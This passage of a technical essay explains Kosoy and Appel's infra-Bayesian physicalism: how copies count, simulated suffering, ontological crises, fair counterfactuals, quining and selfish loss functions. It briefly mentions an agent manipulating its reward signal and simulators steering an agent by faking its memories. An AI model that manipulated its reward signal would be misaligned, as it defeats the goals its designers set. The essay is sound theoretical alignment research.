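Many people would object that two people in identical pain is twice as bad as one. Kosoy answered Filan that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies. If someone moves them side by side, then replaces them with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, it is unclear when two copies become one. It is similarly hard to say whether a computer with thicker wires contains more of the program. This is a good argument against relying on an exact count, but the count could still be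 clear in some cases, such as two servers on different continents.

Extra copies can matter if each leaves an unreliable trace. In the earlier example, a lamp was on with probability 0.9 if a program's output was 0 and 0.2 if it was 1, so the program was unrealized with probability at most 0.3. A second lamp could respond to the output in the same way, with independent errors.

| Output | Both on | Only first on | Only second on | Both off |
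|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.23, so the second lamp lowers the limit from 0.3 to 0.23. If the first lamp had been perfectly reliable, the limit would already have been 0 and the second lamp would have changed nothing.

Kosoy mentioned the rule that copies count only once in a discussion of unbounded utilities, which can lead an agent to chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Under this rule, repeating one good experience can't produce an enormous payoff. But she considers the problem of unbounded utilities almost independent of physicalism, and thinks a physicalist's loss should be bounded for the same reason as a Cartesian agent's. She also says that copies may matter indirectly, as parts of a more complex computation. For example, a conversation between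 two identical people is a different program from either person alone.

Near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies. A thousand identical runs of a happy afternoon count as one. But if each run has a different speck of dust on the windowsill, they are a thousand different computations, and a loss function that adds up the value of each would count a thousand afternoons. A designer could choose a loss function that ignores the dust, but would then have to decide which other differences to ignore.

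### Simulated suffering

The loss does not depend on what runs a program. If minds are computations, and L penalizes the program of a person in agony, a simulation of that person is as bad as the original. The simulation might run on a supercomputer, or inside the agent's own reasoning when the agent tries to predict how someone will react. Writers on AI safety call harm to simulated minds "mindcrime".

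The monotonicity principle rules out such a penalty in the 2021 theory. Kosoy told Filan that the theory's agents cannot prefer that a program not run. The 2025 revision removes this restriction, so the agent can treat the simulation as a harm.

An agent with this kind of loss can still reason about suffering. Suppose a program outputs a person's reaction to being caught in a storm, and the possible outputs are agony, discomfort, indifference and pleasure. The agent might infer from general knowledge that the reaction would be agony or discomfort, without working out which. This excludes two outputs from α but does not realize the program. The designer of L decides how much a partial result should count. An agent that avoided every detailed simulation might learn too little. The designer could let it disregard harm done on a single trusted computer, but this would weaken the protection.

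When exact copies of a computation count once, replaying a simulation of torture adds nothing to the loss, and neither does simulating exactly what a real person has already suffered. This is because Kosoy describes the physical states in Φ as whole histories of the universe, so a computation that runs at any time is manifest in that history. Anyone who thinks each replay is a new wrong has a reason to reject this way of representing values, even if they accept that the simulated person has a mind.

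### Valuing matter or experience as such

Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum universe. Kosoy accepted that the loss function cannot really distinguish between them. She said that for a computationalist, there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. She granted that some people may find this objectionable, but said others may find it liberating because it removes the puzzle of what separates a simulation from reality. She also asked why whether she likes trees and happy people should depend on whether the universe is made of strings or quarks.

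A person could want a redwood forest made of wood and refuse a perfect simulation of one. A computationalist could offer a richer computation that includes the soil, the climate, and hikers whose beliefs about the forest are true, which would answer some common complaints about simulations, such as that they deceive people. But a large enough simulation would include all of this, and the person would still want the wood. Their values are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a loss function on pairs can represent anyone's values.

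The computationalist can try to change the person's mind instead. The forests people already love may be patterns in some deeper computation, and learning that they are would hardly be a reason to stop loving them or to call them worthless. This is a fair argument against caring a great deal about the substrate, but it doesn't show that the preference is incoherent.

Someone who values experience itself may have a different objection. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a given program on a given input, where a trace is the sequence of states in a single run. Bishop concludes that if this is correct, feelings and visual experiences can never have a functional explanation. The bridge transform does not count a matching trace as a realized program, but this result depends on what would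 happen if the output were different, and Bishop's paper is a reply to Chalmers's use of counterfactuals. If counterfactuals have no bearing on what a system feels, the transform cannot be used to tell where experience occurs. An agent meant to create happy experiences could then run all the right computations and create none, and no pair (y, α) would show the difference.

A computationalist can reply that whatever people say about their experience, including that it is more than computation, is an output of the program their brain runs. A simulation of the brain would produce the same statements, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence that experience involves anything more. This makes the objection difficult to test but does not refute it. A designer who wants an agent to care about people's experiences still has to assume that minds are computations, because the mathematics of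 the loss function does not establish it.

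## Keeping a goal when the theory of the world changes

Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and its first model of the world is a list of objects. Its loss falls as the number of paperclips on the list rises. The agent then learns physics and adopts a more accurate model, which describes the world in terms of quantum fields. This model has no list of objects, so the loss is undefined for every state it allows.

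An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to an ontology it no longer believes in. In this literature, an ontology is the set of states and objects a model uses to describe the world. Keeping the old model is a poor solution, because an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can probably make more of them if it understands quantum fields.

The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc (2011). *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent first understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. AIXI never has this problem, because its goal refers only to its percepts, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for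 the changes people want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

### Translating a utility function between models

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function from an old finite state model O₀ to a new one, O₁. In both models, the agent acts at each step, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a state of O₁ is then the average of U over its distribution.

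To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. One can predict the effect of an action x in O₁ by translating the state into O₀, applying x there, and translating the result back. If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the two models' transition probability matrices for x, then φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about observations after translation. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

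In the one worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The third column of the table below gives the translated utilities. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the second of the four cells.

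| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility, goal is the right end | Utility, goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But even in this example, the search got stuck in several inferior solutions, and these maps are the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies, and leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. The method is far from being able to handle a model made of quantum fields.

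Another problem, which more computing power would not fix, is that the search for φ ignores the goal. Suppose both models include a sealed box that may or may not contain a paperclip, and no action or observation depends on its contents. A map that swaps "full" and "empty" then has the same error as one that doesn't, so the translation could reverse a goal about what is in the box. The two models share only actions and observations, which can't determine how to translate something the agent never sees.

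### A fixed vocabulary for value

A physicalist could try a similar repair by choosing a set of states Φ₀ in which the goal is easy to state, such as possible inventories of paperclips, and requiring every hypothesis to come with a map ν: Φ → Φ₀ from its own physical states to these. The loss is then a function on Φ₀, and ν makes it possible to apply that loss to each hypothesis's states. Kosoy and Appel consider this and reject it because ν is another bridge rule, one that translates quantum fields into paperclips instead of camera pixels.

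A version of the towel example from the first section therefore applies here. Suppose ν takes 5,000 bits to describe, most of them needed to say which arrangements of fields count as paperclips. A hypothesis that contains ν can use its output for other purposes with few extra bits. Kosoy and Appel's example is the hypothesis that if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles. This might add only 20 bits, in which case the agent gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A hypothesis without ν would take thousands of bits to state the same exception, because it would have to define paperclips from scratch. Observation would not rule out the exception as long as one paperclip somewhere was another color.

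The simulators from the first section could exploit ν too. They would use the vocabulary of Φ₀ to write a description of our world into their electron spins. The agent would favor their universe for the same reason as before, and the number of paperclips there would be whatever the simulators chose to write.

These objections assume that each hypothesis comes with its own ν. A fixed procedure could instead derive ν from the structure of each hypothesis, as de Blanc does with φ. This would prevent a convenient map from being built into a hypothesis. However, de Blanc's procedure requires both models to share the agent's actions and observations, which have no special status in a physicalist hypothesis. Nobody has shown how to match the models without them.

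### The same programs under every theory

A loss on elΓ, the set of pairs (y, α), doesn't need such a map, because every hypothesis uses the same Γ. A change in physical theory doesn't change the list of programs or their possible outputs.

The physicalist paperclip maximizer that Kosoy described on AXRP works like the diamond-seeking agent in the previous section. It wants the universe to run simulations with many paperclips in them. When the agent switches to a theory of quantum fields, it still wants the same simulations to run, but it now checks whether the state of the fields depends on their outputs.

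A hypothesis must still specify how physical states depend on programs, which may look like the same bridge rule in a new place. For the laws of physics themselves, this dependence is easy to specify. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule. The natural link pairs each possible history of the grid with the computational universes in which the rule's program produces that history, without any reference to paperclips.

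A contrived hypothesis could still tie the fine-structure constant to the output of a program that checks the color of paperclips, but it would have to specify which program on the list it means. If the list contains every program up to some great length, this takes about as many bits as defining a paperclip, so the hypothesis gets very little weight. But if the list were short and consisted mostly of programs the designer cared about, a few bits would be enough, and the problem with ν would return. The defense therefore needs a long list and, like the reply to Putnam, a simplicity prior, which here must penalize the bits used to specify a program on the list.

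### What a finer description can add

Two of Kosoy and Appel's results concern an agent that comes to describe the same world in more detail. Let t be the function that takes each fine physical state to the coarse state it belongs to, for instance from an arrangement of atoms to the position of a tennis ball. Proposition 2.10 is

(id × t)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)∗ Θ),

where Θ is the fine hypothesis, Br is the bridge transform, and (id × t)∗ means replacing each fine state by its coarse state and leaving everything else alone. On the left, the agent transforms the detailed hypothesis and then discards the detail. On the right, it discards the detail first. The left side is contained in the right, so the detailed hypothesis never gives a less informative belief about which programs the universe runs. The worst case over a smaller set can't be worse, so a policy's loss under the hypothesis never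 rises when the agent adds detail.

Proposition 2.11 covers detail that depends on computations only through the coarse state. Given the coarse state, one could fill in such detail without running any further programs. Adding it changes neither the belief about pairs (y, α) nor the loss.

The lamp from earlier sections shows the difference. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and 0.2 if the program outputs 1, so the program is unrealized with probability at most 0.3. Suppose a finer description also records whether a moth is nearby. Moths respond only to the light, and one is nearby with probability 0.5 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. Another finer description also records the lamp, but adds whether the chip running the program is warm. The chip is warm with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if the output is 1, whether or not the lamp is on.

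| Detail added | Output | On, detail present | On, detail absent | Off, detail present | Off, detail absent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Moth | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Moth | Smaller of the two | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Warm chip | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Warm chip | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1 |
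| Warm chip | Smaller of the two | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The limit stays at 0.30 with the moth, as Proposition 2.11 requires, but falls to 0.25 with the warm chip. An agent that wants the program to run can therefore ignore moths but has a reason to learn about chips.

Both propositions assume that the fine description agrees with the coarse one. Many changes of theory violate this assumption. Quantum mechanics contradicts classical mechanics in places, and a five-cell corridor is not a more detailed description of a four-cell one. After such a change the loss still has a value, but the propositions don't determine how it compares with the old value.

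### Choosing an ontology by assertion

A reader of the original post asked Kosoy what Φ was for, since the loss discards it, and how it was supposed to solve the problem of matching ontologies. Kosoy replied that the theory solves this problem by taking Γ × 2^Γ as the correct ontology, into which other ontologies can be translated using existing techniques, and that Φ was not meant to solve it. She added that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without Φ, although specifying the right prior might require it.

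This answer makes clear that the solution is partly a stipulation. Its advantage over goals about inventories or atoms is that no discovery in physics could show that programs don't have outputs. But the goal also can't change in response to such discoveries. On AXRP, Filan described someone who wants chairs if the world is classical, but would want sofas on learning that it is quantum. Kosoy said that in some sense a physicalist agent cannot have this preference. The example is unusual, but people do sometimes revise what they want when they learn what the world is like, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it before building agents to serve human values.

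The stipulation also requires the designer to translate the goal into programs in advance. For paperclips, the program has to simulate some theory of physics, and that theory will probably be wrong in detail. Suppose the designer uses classical mechanics and the world is quantum. The universe then realizes the classical program only to the extent that physical states depend on its outputs. If the agent's hypothesis includes the mathematical belief that the classical program nearly always agrees with a coarse summary of the quantum one, a factory full of real paperclips can make most of the classical output manifest. If the hypothesis doesn't link the two programs, the factory's state is compatible with any classical output, and the program is unrealized however many paperclips the factory makes. The loss would have a value in every state, but making paperclips would not improve it.

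Small errors can also add up. Suppose a program outputs a history of N bits, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about them, and the physical world matches each bit independently with probability 0.999. The whole history matches with probability q = 0.999^N. The bridge transform allows the program to be less than fully realized whenever there is a mismatch, and also in an equal share of the cases without one, because a different output with a mismatch could have produced the same physical record. The probability that the program is less than fully realized can therefore be as high as 2(1 − q), capped at 1. This bound is 0.002 for one bit and about 0.19 for 100 bits, and it reaches 1 at 693 bits. A computer that simulated the factory without errors would realize the program completely. An agent whose loss required full realization would prefer the simulation to the factory, even if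 its designer wanted paperclips to hold paper together.

A designer can soften this requirement. The loss could depend on the smallest number of paperclips in any member of α, so that doubt about a few bits would change the loss only slightly. Or the program could output only coarse facts that classical and quantum mechanics agree about, such as whether a box contains a paperclip. Kosoy and Appel suggest filling the gaps in an incomplete theory with Knightian uncertainty about how the world evolves there. A reader asked for evidence that this turns rough models of physics into good loss functions. The question is reasonable because the designer has to decide which errors are harmless before knowing the true physics.

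## How the agent's own source code enters

Kosoy and Appel write G for the agent's source code and G(h) for the computation that takes a history h and outputs an action. The list of programs behind Γ includes G(h) for every possible history h. The agent's action after each history is then a fact about computations, like the product of 7 and 9, and each computational universe y assigns it a value.

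The programs on the list may output only single bits, while the agent may have many actions. Each G(h) is therefore a fixed number of programs, each of which outputs one symbol of a code for the action. G_y(h) is the action found by decoding the outputs y assigns to these programs. With four actions, for example, two one-bit programs are enough. If 10 stands for "turn left" and 01 for "turn right", and y assigns the programs 1 and 0, then G_y(h) is "turn left". Another universe in Γ might assign them 0 and 1, so that the same source code turns right on the same history. G really outputs at most one of these actions, but the agent does not know which until it has decided.

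This is how the agent locates itself in a hypothesis. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, an agent that sees a red room will raise either its left or its right hand. If the physical world would look different depending on which hand G raises when its input is a red room, the agent should expect to see a red room.

### "My happiness" and "Alice's happiness"

The agent's source code affects the loss of a policy π in two ways. First, the counterfactual keeps only the pairs (y, α) that fit π, and whether a pair fits depends on the actions G_y(h). Second, if the agent's goal refers to the agent, the loss function itself depends on the source code.

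Kosoy and Appel compare an agent that maximizes its own happiness with one that maximizes Alice's. "My happiness" refers to something different for each agent, while "Alice's happiness" does not, so they let L take the agent's source code as an extra argument alongside the pair (y, α). A loss about Alice doesn't depend on this argument, but a selfish agent's loss uses it to find the histories on which the agent's own code runs.

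If Alice and Bob each care only about their own happiness, they can have the same formula for L and still want different things. To adopt Alice's goal, Bob would have to set the extra argument to Alice's code. Similarly, an AI meant to serve a selfish user would look after itself if its designers copied the user's formula without setting the argument to the user's code.

### The naive and fair counterfactuals

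Under the simplest rule, a pair fits π if G_y(h) = π(h) for every history h. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual. It follows Dai's updateless decision theory, but they object that it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone runs with fake memories.

Their alternative, the "fair" counterfactual, requires G_y(h) = π(h) only for histories in a set written H_yα. A history h belongs to this set if it meets two conditions:

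1. Take any earlier point in h, and let g be the history up to that point and a the action that h records next. Then G_y′(g) = a for every y′ in α.
2. At least one complete destiny that begins with h is consistent with y.

The first condition requires the members of α to agree about what G did at each earlier step, which means that the universe ran G there. The action they agree on must also match the one in the agent's memory. The condition does not require the universe to run G on h itself. The empty history has no earlier steps, so it automatically meets the condition, and the agent is therefore always responsible for its first action.

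The second condition concerns a computer that the theory gives the agent for running experiments. The agent's commands to the computer are actions, and the results it reads are observations. The set-up includes a relation C that specifies which destinies are consistent with which computational universes. Suppose the agent asks for 7 × 9 and reads 42. If y assigns the product its correct value of 63, no destiny in which the agent reads 42 is consistent with y, so the agent is not responsible for what it does afterwards. In a universe where the product is 42, the agent can be responsible for what it does after the same history. Unlike the first condition, which involves every member of α, this one involves only y.

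### A false memory

Suppose the agent has two actions, a and b, and one possible observation, o. Its policy π is to choose b at the start and a at the second step, whatever it remembers. In the real world, G chooses b, sees o and then chooses a. Elsewhere, a simulator runs G with a memory of having chosen a at the start, and this copy outputs b. The physical world records all three outputs, so α contains only y.

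| History | Action under π | Action G_y(h) | In H_yα? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | b | b | Yes |
| Chose b, saw o | a | a | Yes |
| Chose a, saw o | a | b | No, because G chose b at the start |

The last row keeps this pair from fitting π under the naive rule, but the pair does fit under the fair rule. When the agent evaluates π by the fair rule, it therefore treats the simulated copy as outside its control and assumes the worst about what the copy will do.

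The simulator could also give the agent a memory in which every action is one it would have chosen, but without running G on some of the steps. This fails the first condition too, unless the universe runs G on the skipped steps somewhere else. Kosoy said on AXRP that the continuity she requires is logical, not physical. An agent that wakes from anesthesia has a continuous history, because its sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

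Logical continuity also means a fabricated observation can count as real. If a simulator shows G a red sky that never existed, and runs G on every step from then on, every resulting history meets the first condition. The agent then has two continuations, one of them in the simulator. The first condition excludes only memories with missing steps or with actions the agent did not choose.

This matters for Dai's coin toss, in which a predictor rewards the agent on tails if it would have paid $100 on heads. Suppose the agent takes one step, sees the coin and must immediately decide whether to pay. On tails, the predictor runs G on a history that differs from the real one only in the final observation. The real agent has already taken the earlier step, so the history counts and the agent still has a reason to pay. If another step came between seeing heads and paying, the predictor would have to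 run G on that step as well. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes these agents as using functional decision theory, which likewise evaluates a choice by supposing that the agent's program gives a certain output wherever it runs. Under the fair rule, this supposition applies only to continuous histories.

### Why learning needs trusted memories

To learn from an experiment, an agent has to remember the result and act on it. Kosoy explained on AXRP that under the naive rule, the agent cannot rely on this memory, because someone may be running the agent with the memory already in place.

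For example, suppose an agent wants a program Q to run, so its loss is 1 if Q is unrealized and 0 otherwise. It checks a colored light, waits one step, and then pulls a left or right lever. It has two hypotheses:

- Under the red hypothesis, which has weight 0.4, the light is red, and the left lever starts a machine that runs Q and displays the output.
- Under the green hypothesis, which has weight 0.6, the light is green and the levers do nothing. However, a simulator runs G with a complete memory of seeing a red light and then waiting. Nothing runs G on the step just after the red light. If the simulated copy pulls the right lever, the simulator runs Q and displays the output.

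The table gives the worst expected loss for each response to a remembered red light.

| Response | Red hypothesis | Green, naive rule | Green, fair rule | Total, naive rule | Total, fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The naive agent pulls the right lever after seeing a red light, even though the left lever is correct whenever the light really is red. Checking the light ten times would not help if the simulator faked a memory of ten checks. The fair agent pulls the left lever because, under the green hypothesis, it isn't responsible for the simulated copy, so its loss there is 1 whichever response it plans.

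The fair agent also does no worse for having to find out which hypothesis is true. If someone told it in advance, its loss would still be 0 under red and 1 under green, an average of 0.6. A naive agent told in advance would pull left under red and right under green, for a loss of 0, but the lowest loss it can achieve by checking the light is 0.4.

Kosoy expects such guarantees to be provable. She told AXRP that if an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, its loss should be the same as if it had known from the start. A similar guarantee should hold when the agent can run a computation without incurring any loss. But the 2021 article contains no such theorem, and Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative for that reason.

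Under the fair rule, whether a pair fits π depends only on what π does on histories that are possible under π, which counts in the rule's favor. If π starts with b, then G chooses b at the start in every pair that fits π. A history that starts with a then fails the first condition, so what π prescribes there doesn't matter. With two actions, two observations and three steps, there are 21 histories and 2^21, or about two million, policies. The fair rule distinguishes at most 2^7, or 128, of them, because only seven of a policy's choices matter, namely its first action, two responses to the first observation and four to the second. This property is sensible, but it falls well short of showing that the agent learns.

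The rule also has a drawback. In the example, the simulated copy runs G, so if G pulls the right lever when it remembers a red light, Q runs under the green hypothesis. The fair agent ignores this effect, so it would still pull left even if the red hypothesis had a weight of only 0.01, and Q would go unrealized with probability 0.99. Pulling right would reduce this to 0.01. Someone who thinks an agent should answer for everything its program does will regard this as a mistake. The argument for the rule is that an agent without it could never trust its memory, and a simulator could control its behavior by faking memories often enough.

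Kosoy has since proposed another definition of learning. It covers only hypotheses about computable mathematics, because an agent exploring the physical world may make an irreversible mistake before it has learned enough to avoid one. The agent has one module that learns and another that runs computations for the learner. The counterfactual applies only to copies of the learner that are connected to a working version of the other module. This keeps the idea behind the second condition, since the learner must be able to trust the results it receives.

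### How a program can know its own code

To use either counterfactual, the agent has to know which programs on the list are its own. A program can produce its own full text with a trick called quining. This avoids storing a complete copy of the text inside the program, which would require a copy within that copy, and so on without end. An English version is the instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. A program can do the same by storing a description of most of itself and using it twice, once as instructions and once as data.

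The agent can reconstruct G in this way, calculate the loss of every policy and follow the best one it finds. This isn't circular, because the agent knows G's text but has Knightian uncertainty about its output while it compares the policies. The agent still has to learn what is in its computer's memory and what voltages are on its wires as it would any other physical facts, because it can't get them by quining.

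AIXI can't use this trick because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to reproduce. This also means there is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI. Kosoy doubts that AIXI could discover physicalism for itself, because a hypothesis that located AIXI by its code would be infinitely long. She told AXRP that a Cartesian agent with access to a powerful enough computer might avoid this problem, if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program.

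People don't know their own source code, and an AI might not either. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed uncertainty about the source code as a topic for future research, and expected that handling it would require another variable in each hypothesis. Kosoy later decided that this might be unnecessary. A person who uses the theory as advice about how to act can follow a procedure that quines its own text, without knowing the program their brain runs. When the theory is used to describe another agent, as in Kosoy and Appel's measure of an agent's intelligence, only the person making the description needs to know the code.

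The reply about advice is convincing for goals such as Alice's happiness, but less so for a selfish person, because the procedure's text is not the program whose happiness they care about. They would still need their brain's program as the extra argument of L, and they are uncertain what that program is.

Another complication of quining is that several different programs can meet the same self-referential specification. Each treats its own source code as the agent, and the best behavior under the theory may differ between them. Kosoy suggests that this could be useful in certain puzzles where an updateless agent does worse than one that considers only what its action causes, because even if one version of the updateless agent loses, another might not.

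### Whether the boundary comes back

Kosoy and Appel set out to remove the agent's privileged position, but the agent's source code, G, still has a special place in the counterfactual and sometimes in the loss. The actions, observations, time horizon and relation C are also defined from the agent's side. Kosoy has acknowledged that specifying an agent requires specifying C as well as its source code. The framework also still has a kind of boundary, between a program and its inputs.

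The agent's source code, G, does less harm than the Cartesian boundary because it is not part of the hypotheses. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that the robot or computer housing the agent is just another part of the universe. A hypothesis can describe how the camera works, how it might break and who built it in the same terms as everything else. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the agent sees black has to pick out G on the list, much as the exception about red paperclips had to pick out its program. If G is a million bits long, this reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2^1,000,000.

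This protection again needs a long list. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* mentions that Γ in a toy example may contain only the agent's responses to inputs. With two actions, two observations and two steps, there are five histories, and a hypothesis could single out any of them with three bits. Such models are useful for studying the agent's decisions, but they can't show that the agent has stopped treating itself as special.

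### Which program is the agent?

Suppose engineers compile G into machine code, G′, and install it in a robot. G and G′ output the same action on every history, but they are different programs, and Γ can contain universes in which their outputs differ. If a hypothesis makes the robot's arm depend on G′ but leaves open whether G and G′ agree, then nothing physical depends on G, and every policy has the same loss. The agent would conclude that it has no influence in this universe, even though its compiled code was moving the arm.

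The problem goes away if the hypothesis includes only universes in which G and G′ agree, because the arm's movement then makes the outputs of both manifest. Kosoy and Appel prove a more general result. If a hypothesis makes the outputs of some programs a function of the outputs of others, leaving the dependent programs off the list, applying the bridge transform and filling them in afterwards gives the same result as including them from the start. So it doesn't matter which of two equivalent programs counts as the agent, as long as the agent knows that they are equivalent. Engineers who trust their compiler can build this knowledge in. Equivalence is harder to establish when someone has rewritten the program from scratch to run faster.

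Programs that are only nearly equivalent pose a more serious difficulty. A person who has had three drinks may respond to the same conversation differently than when sober. One could treat the alcohol as part of the input to a single program, or say that the brain is now running another program. For an agent that quines, G is the text it reproduces, but a brain contains no such text, and the theory does not determine which description of the brain to use.

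### Self-modification

Learning does not change which program the agent is. G takes the whole history as input, so it can act differently after a thousand observations and still be G. But if someone replaces the code with a different program, the universe stops running G on later histories. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that being modified can be seen as a special case of being destroyed. An agent with a goal outside itself can still plan for this, because the replacement's outputs are also facts about computations. The agent can compare how well it and the replacement would pursue the goal. Kosoy thinks an infra-Bayesian agent with access to a computer can reason about building a smarter successor even without physicalism.

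Whether a change counts as a replacement depends on what the designer chose as G. Suppose G is a small loader that runs whatever code the agent last wrote, and the history records that code as one of the agent's actions. The agent can then rewrite nearly all of its working code and remain the same program. If G is instead the code that the loader runs, the first edit to that code replaces the agent with a different program.

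Under the fair rule, even a temporary change to an agent's behavior can have lasting effects. Suppose an engineer takes control of a robot for one step and makes it choose a when G would have chosen b. If the robot's log records a as its own action, every later history contains an action that G did not choose, so none of them meets the first condition. The policy's choices for those histories don't affect its loss, so the theory doesn't determine what the robot should do from then on. Any plan that an agent makes once, in advance, can have a gap of this kind, but an agent can fill it by making a new plan at every step. Here the designer can avoid the gap by having the log record b as the action and the engineer's intervention as an observation.

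## Loss functions for an agent that cares about its own experience

A Cartesian agent has a loss function that assigns a number ℓ(d) to every destiny d. Kosoy and Appel convert any such function into a loss on pairs (y, α), so that a physicalist agent can have the same goal. Such an agent is selfish in the sense that its loss depends only on the histories on which its own code runs, but it need not be greedy. For example, an agent that wants its thermometer to read at least 18 degrees is selfish even if its designer chose the goal to keep somebody else warm.

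A Cartesian agent always goes through exactly one complete destiny, but the universe might run several copies of a physicalist agent that see different things, stop running the agent before the time horizon, or never run it at all. The physicalist loss must be defined in all of these cases.

### Experienced histories

Kosoy and Appel first define the experienced histories of a pair, written X_yα. Each of them consists of a history h followed by an action a, and it has to meet two conditions:

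1. h belongs to H_yα, the set of histories for which the fair counterfactual holds the agent responsible. The universe must therefore have run G at every earlier step of h.
2. G_y′(h) = a for every y′ in α, so the universe also runs G on h itself.

Under the second condition, an observation counts only once the agent has responded to it. If a camera records a red light and the power fails before the agent's program runs on the image, the agent has not experienced the red light.

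The physical world must also show exactly what the response is. If it shows only whether two responses were the same, as the lamp did for P and Q, neither history is experienced.

The physicalist loss is

Lphys(y, α) = min max ℓ(d),

where the maximum runs over all destinies d that begin with a given experienced history, and the minimum runs over the experienced histories. In other words, take each experienced history, find the worst way it could have continued, and then use the history for which this worst case is least bad. Lphys depends on the agent's source code because X_yα does.

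### An agent with two steps

Suppose an agent chooses action a or b, observes 0 or 1, and then chooses a or b again, so there are eight destinies. Its loss is 0.2 if it sees 1 and 0.8 if it sees 0, whatever it does. Let the programs on the list be the agent's responses to its five possible histories, so that Γ is the set of its 32 policies. The agent in fact begins with a and then chooses b after either observation. In the table, a1b stands for choosing a, seeing 1 and choosing b, and the number after each history is the loss of its worst continuation.

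| What the universe runs | Policies in α | Experienced histories | Lphys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, which sees 1 | 8 | a (0.8), a1b (0.2) | 0.2 |
| One copy, which sees 0 | 8 | a (0.8), a0b (0.8) | 0.8 |
| One copy, which stops after its first action | 16 | a (0.8) | 0.8 |
| Two copies, which see 0 and 1 | 4 | a (0.8), a0b (0.8), a1b (0.2) | 0.2 |
| No copy | 32 | None | Needs a convention |

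In the first row, the physical world settles the agent's first action and its response to 1. The other three responses remain open, which leaves 2³ = 8 policies in α. Both a and a1b are experienced, because whenever a history is experienced, so are its earlier stages. Only the point at which each copy stops can affect the loss. Every continuation of a longer history also continues the shorter histories it extends, so its worst continuation can't be worse than theirs.

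The copy that stops after its first action never sees 0, but it gets the loss of a copy that did. This would be so even if the agent had been almost certain to see 1 next. The formula takes the worst continuation in the list of destinies, without asking how probable it was. (The monotonicity principle requires a selfish agent to treat an early end as at least this bad.)

In the last row there are no experienced histories, so the minimum is over an empty set and the formula gives no number. The natural finite value to assign is 0.8, the worst loss of any destiny, which makes never running as bad as stopping after the first action. A higher value such as 1 is also possible, but a lower one would violate the monotonicity principle. Infinity, a common convention for the minimum of an empty set, would be a bad choice here. If any hypothesis with positive weight allowed some chance that the universe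 never runs the agent, every policy would have an infinite expected loss and the agent could not choose between them. The choice of value doesn't affect decisions in a universe that certainly contains no copy of the agent.

The table treats each pair as certain, but the bridge transform usually leaves some doubt about which histories the agent experiences. Suppose the agent has chosen a and seen 1, and the only trace of its second action is the unreliable lamp from earlier sections. The lamp leaves a program unrealized with probability up to 0.3, so the worst expected loss is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, even though the agent is certain to see 1 if it sees anything. An agent with this loss would have a reason to leave clear records of its actions, unless the hypothesis describes its memory in enough detail.

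### Copies with different experiences

When two copies see different things, the loss is that of the copy that fares better. A universe with one copy that sees 0 and another that sees 1 therefore has a loss of 0.2, the same as a universe with only the second copy. This is better than a universe with a single copy that has a 90 per cent chance of seeing 1, where the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

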